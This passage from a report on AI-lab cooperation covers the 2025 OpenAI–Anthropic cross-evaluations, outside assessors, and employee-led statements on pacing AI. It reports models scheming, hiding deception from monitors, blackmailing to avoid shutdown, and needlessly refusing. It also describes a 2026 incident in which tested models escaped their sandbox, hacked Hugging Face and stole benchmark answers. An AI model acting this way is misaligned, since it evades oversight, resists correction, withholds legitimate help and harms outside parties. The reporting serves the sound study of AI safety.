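| Putting the developer's instructions first | OpenAI | o3 close behind Claude, the rest further back | Best results |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini strong, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 weaker | Strong, slightly behind o3 |
| Answering factual questions without web search | OpenAI | Seldom refused, made more errors | Refused up to 70% |
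| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 low, o4-mini high | Sonnet 4 low, Opus 4 high |
| Helping with misuse | Anthropic | o3 resistant, the rest much more willing | Resistant, though not immune |
| Endorsing a user's delusions | Anthropic | Most often GPT-4.1 | Most often Opus 4 |
| Blackmail to stay in operation | Anthropic | All attempted it in some scenarios | Both attempted it in some scenarios |
| Refusing needlessly in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | About 4% for o3 | Under 1% for Sonnet 4 |

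The labs differed most clearly over what a model should do when it is unsure. On one of OpenAI's two factual tests, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, but o3 attempted far more questions. If two models are each right 40% of the time when they answer, then out of 100 questions, a model that refuses 70 gets 12 right and 18 wrong, while a model that refuses 10 gets 36 right and 54 wrong. The second model gives 24 more right answers and 36 more wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. OpenAI and Anthropic made this trade-off differently, even though many people at Anthropic used to work at OpenAI.

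For the scheming tests, OpenAI used 13 simulated jobs it had designed with Apollo Research. In one, a model can get access to a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then finds that using it would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each job 100 times and averaged each model's scheming rates across the jobs. A model that schemes every time in one job and never in the other 12 has the same average as a model that schemes 7.7% of the time in every job, so OpenAI also counted the jobs in which each model stayed below certain rates. It found almost no difference between the two companies, although each company's models varied widely.

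When o3 planned to lie, it typically wrote this plainly in its reasoning, while Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with deception even while misleading somebody. This bears directly on the norm of readable reasoning, because a monitor would find Opus 4's deception harder to catch. Some models also wrote that they suspected they were being tested, and may have behaved better as a result.

Anthropic also tested sabotage by checking whether a model could do a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded more often, but mainly because they were better at long tasks in general. Once Anthropic allowed for that, o4-mini was relatively effective. After its tests, Anthropic was not acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control with any of the models, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in all of them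 except o3.

### Limits of the comparison

Both labs warned against using the results to rank the models. One reason is that a lab's tests tend to target the weaknesses of its own models. For example, OpenAI replayed conversations in which people had tricked particular OpenAI models, to see whether users could override a developer's instructions. Nobody had searched for the equivalent weaknesses in Claude, so Claude's slight lead over o3 means little. The models' weaknesses do differ. When OpenAI told models to act as a maths tutor and never give away the answer, Sonnet 4 resisted users who claimed authority but often believed those who said the rules had changed, while o3 did the opposite.

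Unfamiliar software was another problem. Much of Anthropic's testing tools did not follow OpenAI's recommendations for using its API, which may have disadvantaged o3 and o4-mini. Some of Anthropic's tests also required prefilling (writing the first words of a model's answer for it), which OpenAI doesn't offer to outsiders. In its own tests, OpenAI left out an extra layer of developer instructions that its models accept, because Claude has no equivalent. With that layer, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 on the tutor test.

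The automated graders made mistakes too. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, a landlord asks how to disguise discrimination against tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed the lawful criteria for choosing tenants. Such errors affected every model but were more common with Claude. After reading many of the answers themselves, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. A lab that tested only its own models might never have discovered that its grader favoured their style of refusing. Anthropic's testing had a similar weakness, since it relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results.

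Anthropic reported that o3 was better aligned on most measures than Opus 4, Anthropic's own flagship, even though the testing software probably handicapped o3 and the grader was made by Anthropic. These problems make the finding more credible, because it is hard to explain as self-promotion. Anthropic's harsher verdict on o4-mini is less credible, since the same handicap could have contributed to it.

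### What the exercise changed

There is little sign that the results altered either lab's plans. OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its own existing research priorities. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic and harder to misuse, and Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1. The results came too late to affect the release of any model in the study.

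Labs can also test one another's models without an agreement. In a separate study that summer, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into a scenario that gave them an incentive to blackmail someone. Opus 4 blackmailed 96% of the time and GPT-4.1 80% of the time, according to a chart that Willison reproduces. Anthropic later released Petri, a free tool that automates this kind of audit. In 2026, researchers working with Anthropic used it to test models from OpenAI and other rivals, according to Anthropic.

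Compared with that kind of testing, the joint exercise added relaxed safeguards, permission to publish and a considered reply from the other lab. These are useful but take a lot of organising. Anthropic was pleased to have set a precedent but expected such closely coordinated work "to be a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio", as Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. OpenAI thought more standard testing software would make future rounds easier, and suggested that government institutes were well placed to help.

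### Did personal ties make it possible?

Many people could have initiated contact between the companies. Jan Leike, for example, had led safety teams at both. Researchers from the two companies had also just published a joint paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI cites in its report on the exercise. The scheming tests had a connection to both sides too, since the head of Apollo Research had studied under a researcher at Anthropic.

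All this evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI thanked the Anthropic researchers who took part, but did not name them or explain how the exercise began. Friendship may have helped the two teams solve technical problems quickly, and it may have made each more willing to trust the other to report its results fairly. But whoever suggested the exercise, both companies had to agree to it, because researchers need approval to switch off their company's safeguards for a friend at a competitor or to publish a critique of that competitor's products.

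Google DeepMind took no part in the tests, although by some measures it had as many ties to the other two labs as they had to each other, and it had more authors on the monitoring paper than either. Ties between researchers were clearly not enough by themselves. Companies can also cooperate without warm relations if they share a commercial interest. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, describe two companies whose leaders "can't stand each other" but which lobbied together in 2026 to make sure that competitors such as Meta would face the same government rules.

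### The dispute over access to Claude

On August 1, 2025, after the tests but before the labs published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic had learned that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the run-up to GPT-5. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared Claude with its own models. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing products.

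OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry, and said it was disappointed because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes a statement in which Anthropic promised to keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Less than four weeks later, the two companies still published their findings at the same time, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

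Safety cooperation therefore continued despite a commercial dispute, which is encouraging. But safety work is hard to separate from commercial work. OpenAI's internal comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and how Claude responded to prompts about self-harm and defamation. Anthropic's terms depend on the customer's purpose, but Anthropic can't directly observe whether OpenAI is sending a prompt about self-harm to check Claude's safety or to work out how GPT-5 should answer.

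The timing also fits von Hippel's account of know-how trading, in which firms stop sharing when a big contract is at stake. GPT-5 was days from launch, so anything OpenAI learned from Claude was worth more to it than usual. A lab loses little by sharing test results on released models, but unrestricted use of a model is much more valuable to a competitor, and Anthropic withdrew that access.

### The agreement they didn't sign

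The labs came close to a second exercise in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* revealed the talks that September. Earlier in the year, the two companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for flaws and possible dangers. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data, according to a summary in 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

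The companies never signed the deal. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays an account that they reached the contract stage and then abandoned it "for unknown reasons". Ehsan suggests several obstacles. A tester could use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation (distillation), and would also learn where its rival's safeguards fail. If a lab released a model after a competitor had warned it of a danger, the warning could be used against the lab in court. Elon Musk, who has proposed something similar, said the liability in that case "would be enormous".

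The reported terms make some of these explanations more likely than others. Any paying customer could already question the models in the agreement, so a tester would have learned little that was secret. The promise not to keep data would have reduced the risk of distillation, though a lab would have had trouble checking that its rival kept it. Liability seems a stronger reason for lawyers to hesitate, but it isn't a complete explanation either, because the labs had already published flaws in each other's models in 2025.

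Antitrust law may also have worried the lawyers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has called for an antitrust waiver that would let labs test each other's models without their legal departments blocking it, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) describes a suit that four consumers brought in September 2026 over an alleged pact to slow AI, but it came too late to affect the talks.

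Personal ties between the companies had not weakened in the meantime. In July 2026, hundreds of employees at each company signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But commercial rivalry had grown. Both companies were preparing to go public, and executives at each pressed their bankers for information about the other's plans, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. The proposed exercise would have given the testers no more access than the first one had, and it still failed. A decision by the companies probably stopped it, and friendly researchers could not have reversed that decision.

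### Outside assessors instead of rivals

In autumn 2026 both labs invited in outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

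An assessor with this kind of access can examine things that a rival with only API access cannot, including unreleased models and how a lab uses them internally. METR and Redwood Research had already shown how much such access matters. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported on three weeks of testing inside OpenAI, which revealed several ways for an AI agent to avoid the company's monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every run involving models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The 2025 exercise could not have exposed that gap because it was in OpenAI's internal operations, not in a released model.

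Outside assessors also avoid much of the trade-secret problem, since they don't sell a competing model. METR now works inside both companies, so it could in principle tell each one, without passing on technical details, whether the other is keeping its commitments. Labs in a stag hunt would need that kind of verification before they slowed down. How much METR can tell them depends on its confidentiality terms and what each lab lets it publish.

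A rival has an advantage over an assessor because it doesn't need the tested lab's goodwill to stay in business. In The Cognitive Revolution's discussion of the METR and Redwood investigation, podcast host Nathan Labenz said auditors have been saying for years that their top priority has to be getting invited back. A competitor has a strong reason to look for faults, and its researchers know from their own models where to look. It also has a reason to exaggerate what it finds, though neither lab obviously did so in 2025.

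Governments can test models without either motive, but they too may depend on what the labs provide. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI lab. The researchers could read the full chain of thought of the three Claude models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

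## What have risk statements signed across labs changed?

Researchers need their employers' approval to test a competitor's model, but they can sign a public statement in their own names. Employees of leading labs signed four prominent statements about AI risk between 2023 and 2026, but they signed in large numbers only when the text didn't require their own employers to stop anything.

### Three earlier statements

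In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on every lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Few signatories worked at a leading lab, though Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton of DeepMind did. No leading lab paused in response. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, and complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

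In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a much milder statement, a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed, as did many of their employees, which made it a cross-lab statement (a public text signed by staff of two or more competing labs). It asked for no specific action, and the labs went on building larger models. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in a speech that September. Britain held its Bletchley Park summit in November, but its prime minister had met the same three chief executives a week before the statement came out, so his government was already interested.

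In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry. Leo Gao of OpenAI was one of the few lab employees among them. The heads of the leading labs did not sign, and none of their companies accepted the ban.

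Employees who signed either call for a halt were publicly opposing their employer's main business, while the sentence on extinction committed its signatories to nothing. *Pacing the Frontier* therefore needed a request that was specific enough to matter but that a lab's chief scientist could still sign.

### The security incident at Hugging Face

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios.

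On July 16 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. The agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible.

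Five days later OpenAI announced that the models were its own. OpenAI (2026) says it had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws, on the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure the models' full abilities, the company had weakened the safeguards that normally make them refuse to carry out cyberattacks.

The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. The models got online through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with code packages. They then looked for the answers to the test, broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other flaws, and took the answers from its database. OpenAI later found that the models had also got into four accounts on other services, though it had found no other breach on the same scale.

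Hugging Face had stopped the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). So for a few days, a leading lab had lost control of its models and did not know where they had gone. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

Lab employees published their statement a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. That timing fits Haas's theory that leaders listen to experts most after a crisis, but the break-in probably didn't start the campaign. A week is very little time to agree on a text, collect more than a thousand signatures and get two companies' support. The break-in more likely persuaded hesitant people to sign a statement that was already circulating. One of them may have been Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, who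 commented that the break-in was a clear warning sign.

### What the statement requested

*Pacing the Frontier* came out on July 28, 2026. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The signatories warn that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control. They argue that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Pacing here means deliberately controlling how fast AI capabilities advance across all leading developers.

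The statement does not specify the tools, but some signatories offered ideas. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta who works on ExploitGym, wanted any pacing system to depend on risk measurements that others could verify. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted labs to disclose more about what they were training and how they used models internally. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, cites research that found a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if its developer reports enough detail. An inspector could in principle rerun a sample of a lab's declared work and check whether the results match.

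The statement's wording made it easy to sign. The organisers requested only preparation, so people who thought a slowdown was premature could also sign. They avoided the words "pause" and "stop" and didn't spell out how bad the worst outcome could be. thezvi also reads the phrase "building on work already underway" as a pitch to the White House, which could treat the request as an extension of its existing policy.

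OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI, which had helped with the wording, said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic noted that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed, and linked the request to its own research from June. At these two companies, at least, employees weren't pressing for something their employers opposed.

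### Who signed

An early copy of the list, made on the day of publication, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. All but 18 worked at four companies. The researcher Andrew Trask estimated signing rates that evening, when the list had grown slightly, by dividing each company's signatories by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories in the early copy | Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Estimated rate |
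|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not estimated |

The LinkedIn figures are unreliable because some employees have no profile, some people still list a job they have left, and the totals include staff outside research. The figure for Google is the least reliable. It is far below the company's total workforce and seems to cover mainly DeepMind, but the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. Trask also counted signatories by searching the web page for company names, a method that could also count comments mentioning a company.

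Even so, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is too big for such errors to explain easily. OpenAI's 350 signatures would match Anthropic's rate only if OpenAI had about 3,570 employees, roughly a third of the LinkedIn figure. The lead fits the evidence that safety-minded researchers tend to move to Anthropic.

Senior people were much more willing to sign than these rates imply. The first 20 names include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, and Google's vice-president for AI safety. Amodei is the only chief executive among those 20. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Ilya Sutskever as a signatory.

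By July 30 the list had more than 1,290 names, so about 88% of those people had signed by the end of the first day. Many of them must have decided before the public list existed, based on what organisers and colleagues told them, and personal ties may well have mattered at that stage. Each early signature could also help others reach their threshold, in Granovetter's terms. Nearly a quarter of the early signatories withheld their names, perhaps to avoid trouble at work or abuse online, so the option to sign anonymously may have added as many people as friendship did.

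### How far the signatories agreed

The early copy of the list includes 70 comments, in which signatories disagree about nearly everything except the need to prepare:

| Question | One signatory's view | Another's view |
|---|---|---|
| How soon might a slowdown be necessary? | Perhaps in the near future, and it might have to be an indefinite ban (Micah Carroll, OpenAI) | The current pace isn't dangerous yet (Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic) |
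| Who should act first? | The labs, voluntarily, before the government is involved (John Schulman, Thinking Machines) | Democratic processes should set the pace, not individual labs (Jason Wolfe, OpenAI) |
| What about China? | Work with it, because it has shown interest in collaborating on safety (Michael Thiessen, Google) | The United States shouldn't slow down while competitors advance (Dylan Moore, OpenAI) |
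| How much should governments control? | They should impose binding rules now (Francesca Surraco, Anthropic) | They need to understand AI, but might misuse it (Joseph Krisciunas, OpenAI) |

Some people signed with serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, wasn't sure automated AI research was the right thing to pace. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a pause would leave a few people in control of AI, and wanted to find a better mechanism before a crisis forced everyone to accept a bad one.

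Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause, but that can't be true of all of them. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Only about 6% of signatories left comments, and people with strong or unusual opinions may have been more likely to do so, so the comments are better evidence of the range of views than of how common each view is.

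The disagreements also occur within companies. Carroll, Wolfe, Moore, Krisciunas and Clyde all worked at OpenAI. A Google researcher who asked friends there about the company's view on slowing down would have received very different answers. This seriously limits how well one lab can use personal contacts to predict another.

### Common knowledge or understatement?

Schulman signed because the text "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, went further, arguing that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the labs can all see that the others want to slow down too.

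A public list can create common knowledge because all the signatories can read it and know that the others can too. But the only belief that became common knowledge was that many people at each lab wanted the option of a slowdown. The signatures, which two of the companies had officially endorsed, were weak evidence of whether any lab would hold back.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the statement understated the danger. In its first sentence, the signatories say only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that engineers who gave a bridge similar odds of collapsing would close it at once. He suspected that ordinary readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models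 breaking into other companies, while many signatories would be thinking of AI that replaces humanity. He also doubted that better security or oversight would help much against machines that were improving themselves.

Soares still called the statement progress, though he would have preferred it to mention an option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. thezvi also preferred that version but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures, and he defended the ambiguity as deliberate.

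That defence is probably right about the number of signatures, but it weakens Schulman's case. Common knowledge requires people to understand a text in the same way. If one person signed to prevent extinction and another to prevent more break-ins, each can see the other's name and still be wrong about what the other would accept. The comments help somewhat because they let signatories explain what they meant, but most didn't write one.

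### The charge of self-interest

Other critics doubted the signatories' motives. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). This criticism is partly fair to Amodei, who runs a lab, but much less so to an engineer at Google. The competitive pressure cited in the statement is a partial answer, but OpenAI's training pause that summer shows that a company can slow down on its own for a while.

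A second complaint is that large labs call for safety rules in order to shut out smaller competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* had made this charge against an essay that Amodei published in June, and critics revived it against the July statement. A pacing system would restrict the leading labs first, which would cost them revenue, but it could also preserve their lead if it slowed their competitors just as much. The effect would depend on details that the statement does not give. Some signatories shared the critics' worry. Krisciunas wrote that he was firmly opposed to regulatory capture, which is when an industry bends rules in its own favour.

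According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft joined a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, a few days before the statement. Open models make it easier for small companies to compete, so supporting them doesn't fit a simple plot to exclude competitors. But nobody can recall open models once they are released, so Altman was in effect supporting both pacing and something that would make it harder.

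The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down, which is a problem whatever anyone's motives are. The signatories had asked for an international effort for this reason, but the government they were asking had argued that international rules would hold America back against China.

### Effects on public debate

The statement most clearly changed how people talked about slowing AI. Earlier campaigns had asked for a pause or a ban, which allowed opponents to treat any slowdown as a complete stop. Lab leaders could use the word "pacing" about their own plans. It appeared in the titles of OpenAI's August post about suspending training and Amodei's September essay calling for slower progress. Altman was already talking about pacing in July, so the statement did more to spread the idea than to create it.

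People soon began to argue about what "pacing" required. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said it meant that labs should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not that they should delay by a fixed amount. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her remark, notes that nothing guaranteed labs would do so. Under Toner's definition, a lab that met its safety standards quickly could claim to be pacing itself without slowing down, whereas Klingner and Gao wanted the whole race to slow down.

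The statement also changed who was making the argument. Supporters of the 2023 and 2025 calls for a halt were mostly outsiders, whom the labs could dismiss as uninformed. It is harder to dismiss the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta that way. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, became more optimistic about how carefully the world would handle AI, largely because of the statement. He presented his forecasts as guesses, but they show that a well-connected observer hadn't expected so many insiders to sign.

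### Effects on government

The signatories addressed their request to the US government, but it has had much less effect there. The government was already intervening in frontier AI before they published it. President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2. Officials had also used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, with few public rules for either decision. At the same time, reports that officials had told the government's testing centre to stop publishing its findings prompted a letter of concern from a Republican senator (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Song and Wolfe, by contrast, wanted more to be published about frontier models.

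Some officials and politicians engaged with the idea. Altman talked to the White House about tools for pacing, and wanted the government to control them rather than any one company. Congressman Ted Lieu linked the statement to a proposed AI "kill switch" law. By early August the administration was close to issuing a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models. But that process was already on its way, and it would review models one at a time rather than control how fast the whole frontier moves.

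OpenAI also voluntarily told the administration that it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This was useful information for any government that wanted to monitor frontier AI, but OpenAI chose whether to share it.

White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world were still divided about how to balance safety and innovation when Amodei called for an actual slowdown in September. No international system for pacing AI existed by early December 2026. Four months is a short time to build one, so its absence doesn't prove that the request failed, but the people who signed to have an option ready for a crisis still didn't have one.

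### Effects on company conduct

The statement probably didn't cause OpenAI's training pause, the most obvious candidate for a change in behaviour. Altman was already saying in July that the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause. In August OpenAI named that incident and the evidence about Astra's abilities as the reasons for its new precautions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that experts put the computing cost of investigating the break-in alone at $4 million to $15 million, so OpenAI also had a financial reason to avoid another one.

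A senior employee's signature can do little to bind their employer, as happened at Meta. The 62 signatures from Meta did not change Mark Zuckerberg's position. On the day the company's chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and published his own plan for spreading powerful AI widely. In September, he opposed a common pace for the industry.

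The events of September are better evidence that such statements had some influence. The leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours, by Berkowitz's count, after years of rarely agreeing on anything. Six weeks earlier, hundreds of their employees had shown that this position would be popular at several of the companies. An executive who knows this has less reason to fear that staff will quit in protest at a slowdown, and more reason to believe that rival executives are under the same pressure.

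But leaders didn't need support from their employees to agree. Musk endorsed the slower pace even though his company was, as thezvi noted, conspicuously missing from the July list. Amodei's explanation for changing his mind begins with how fast AI had advanced since the summer, which he could see without the statement. The statement may have made it easier for leaders to agree in September, but they had other sufficient reasons to do so.

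The July statement, which was meant to make coordination easier, also created a legal risk. The September lawsuit over an alleged pact to slow AI cites the statement, and that could make company lawyers more cautious about coordination.

Schulman had hoped that the labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI and the planned joint standards body partly fulfill that hope, but both projects have other causes, including the break-in and the labs' wish to influence future regulation.

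## When can lab employees acting together move their employers?

Many lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* with their employers' approval, but getting an employer to change its position is harder. Since 2018, AI researchers have tried petitions, court filings, threats to quit and public resignations, with mixed results. The number of people involved explains little of the difference. Thirteen people who signed a letter in 2024 eventually got part of what they wanted, while about 1,000 Google employees who signed one in 2026 apparently got nothing.

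### Where employees' power comes from

Researchers have power over a lab mainly because they are hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the most sought-after people pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi's outlet, Axios, that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. When a researcher leaves for a competitor, the lab loses their skills and also strengthens a rival. Researchers also know things that outsiders don't, such as how a model behaved before its release, and the labs let them post fairly freely on X.

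Lab employees have leverage partly because of the race that many of them want to slow. Labs worry about losing researchers because rivals are bidding for the same people. If all the labs slowed down together and stopped bidding, a threat to leave would put less pressure on them.

Several things discourage employees from using their power. Those who resign lose their unvested shares, and those who stay have a financial reason to want the company to grow. Confidentiality agreements limit what they can reveal. They may also fear that speaking out will damage their careers, or that the company will replace them, perhaps with AI. Protest inside a company can also fail. New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and some described leaders who listened carefully and promised change but did not act.

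### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran a nonprofit whose duty was to its mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors or staff. Three days after the dismissal, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to remove Altman. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept a board seat.

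The threat was believable because the employees had very little to lose by leaving. According to their letter, Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. They could also see how many colleagues had signed, so nobody had to fear leaving almost alone. Equity usually discourages protest, but here it gave employees a reason to join, because investors had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale at risk. The directors could meet the demand in a day, and refusing might have left them with no company to govern.

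The employees used this power against the only people with the authority to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its business. The directors gave almost no details at the time about why they fired Altman, so the revolt doesn't show that employees chose money over safety. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, gave a fuller account that May on The TED AI Show. She said that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT's launch in advance or disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The revolt still set a discouraging precedent for restraint, because a future board that wanted to halt a profitable project would have to consider that the staff might leave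 and continue the work elsewhere.

Contacts between labs didn't help the directors either. They approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking. Only seven of the 13 gave their names, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

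The signatories wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after those routes had failed. Existing whistleblower laws offered little help because they mostly protected people who reported illegal conduct, and few laws covered the risks that worried the signatories.

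Press coverage had already won them one concession. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the letter, had refused though he expected that to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise before the letter came out. One well-documented story achieved more here than a long list of signatures could have, because OpenAI could not easily defend the terms in public.

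Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. The lack of detail is a weakness in a public campaign, but it was hard to avoid because the signatories were still bound by the confidentiality agreements they were protesting.

Employees then tried to influence a government directly. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, let the state sue them over catastrophic harm, and protected whistleblowers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, so some signatories were publicly contradicting their employers. Newsom vetoed the bill later that month. A threat to leave OpenAI or Google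 would have meant little to him, and he was also hearing from the companies.

A year later, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which includes some of the protection both groups had wanted. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. The law also bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

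SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law makes reporting through a formal channel safer, but it doesn't protect a researcher who takes the same information to a journalist or a friend at a rival lab, so those informal channels remain as risky as before.

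### "We Will Not Be Divided"

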